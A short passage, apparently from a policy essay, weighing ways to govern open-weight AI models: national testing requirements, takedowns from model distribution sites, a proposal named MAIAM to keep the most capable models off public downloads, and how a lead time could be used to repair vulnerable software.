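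A national law could require that test of domestic developers but not of a foreign company such as Moonshot. Governments could order the websites that distribute models to remove a dangerous one, although Perez found no AI instrument aimed at such sites. Removal would slow new downloads but leave existing copies in use.

MAIAM would keep the most capable models off public download sites. This would preserve control over models from countries that adopted the rule, but it would disadvantage independent researchers and states that want a model no foreign government can switch off. It would also weaken the checks that supporters of several centres want, because outsiders can study published weights without a developer's permission.

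Supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly argue that strict rules for American models lose value if a Chinese alternative is close behind, but defenders can use even a few months' lead to repair vulnerable software. A framework should specify who gets a restricted model during that time and who pays for the repairs, especially to open-source software.
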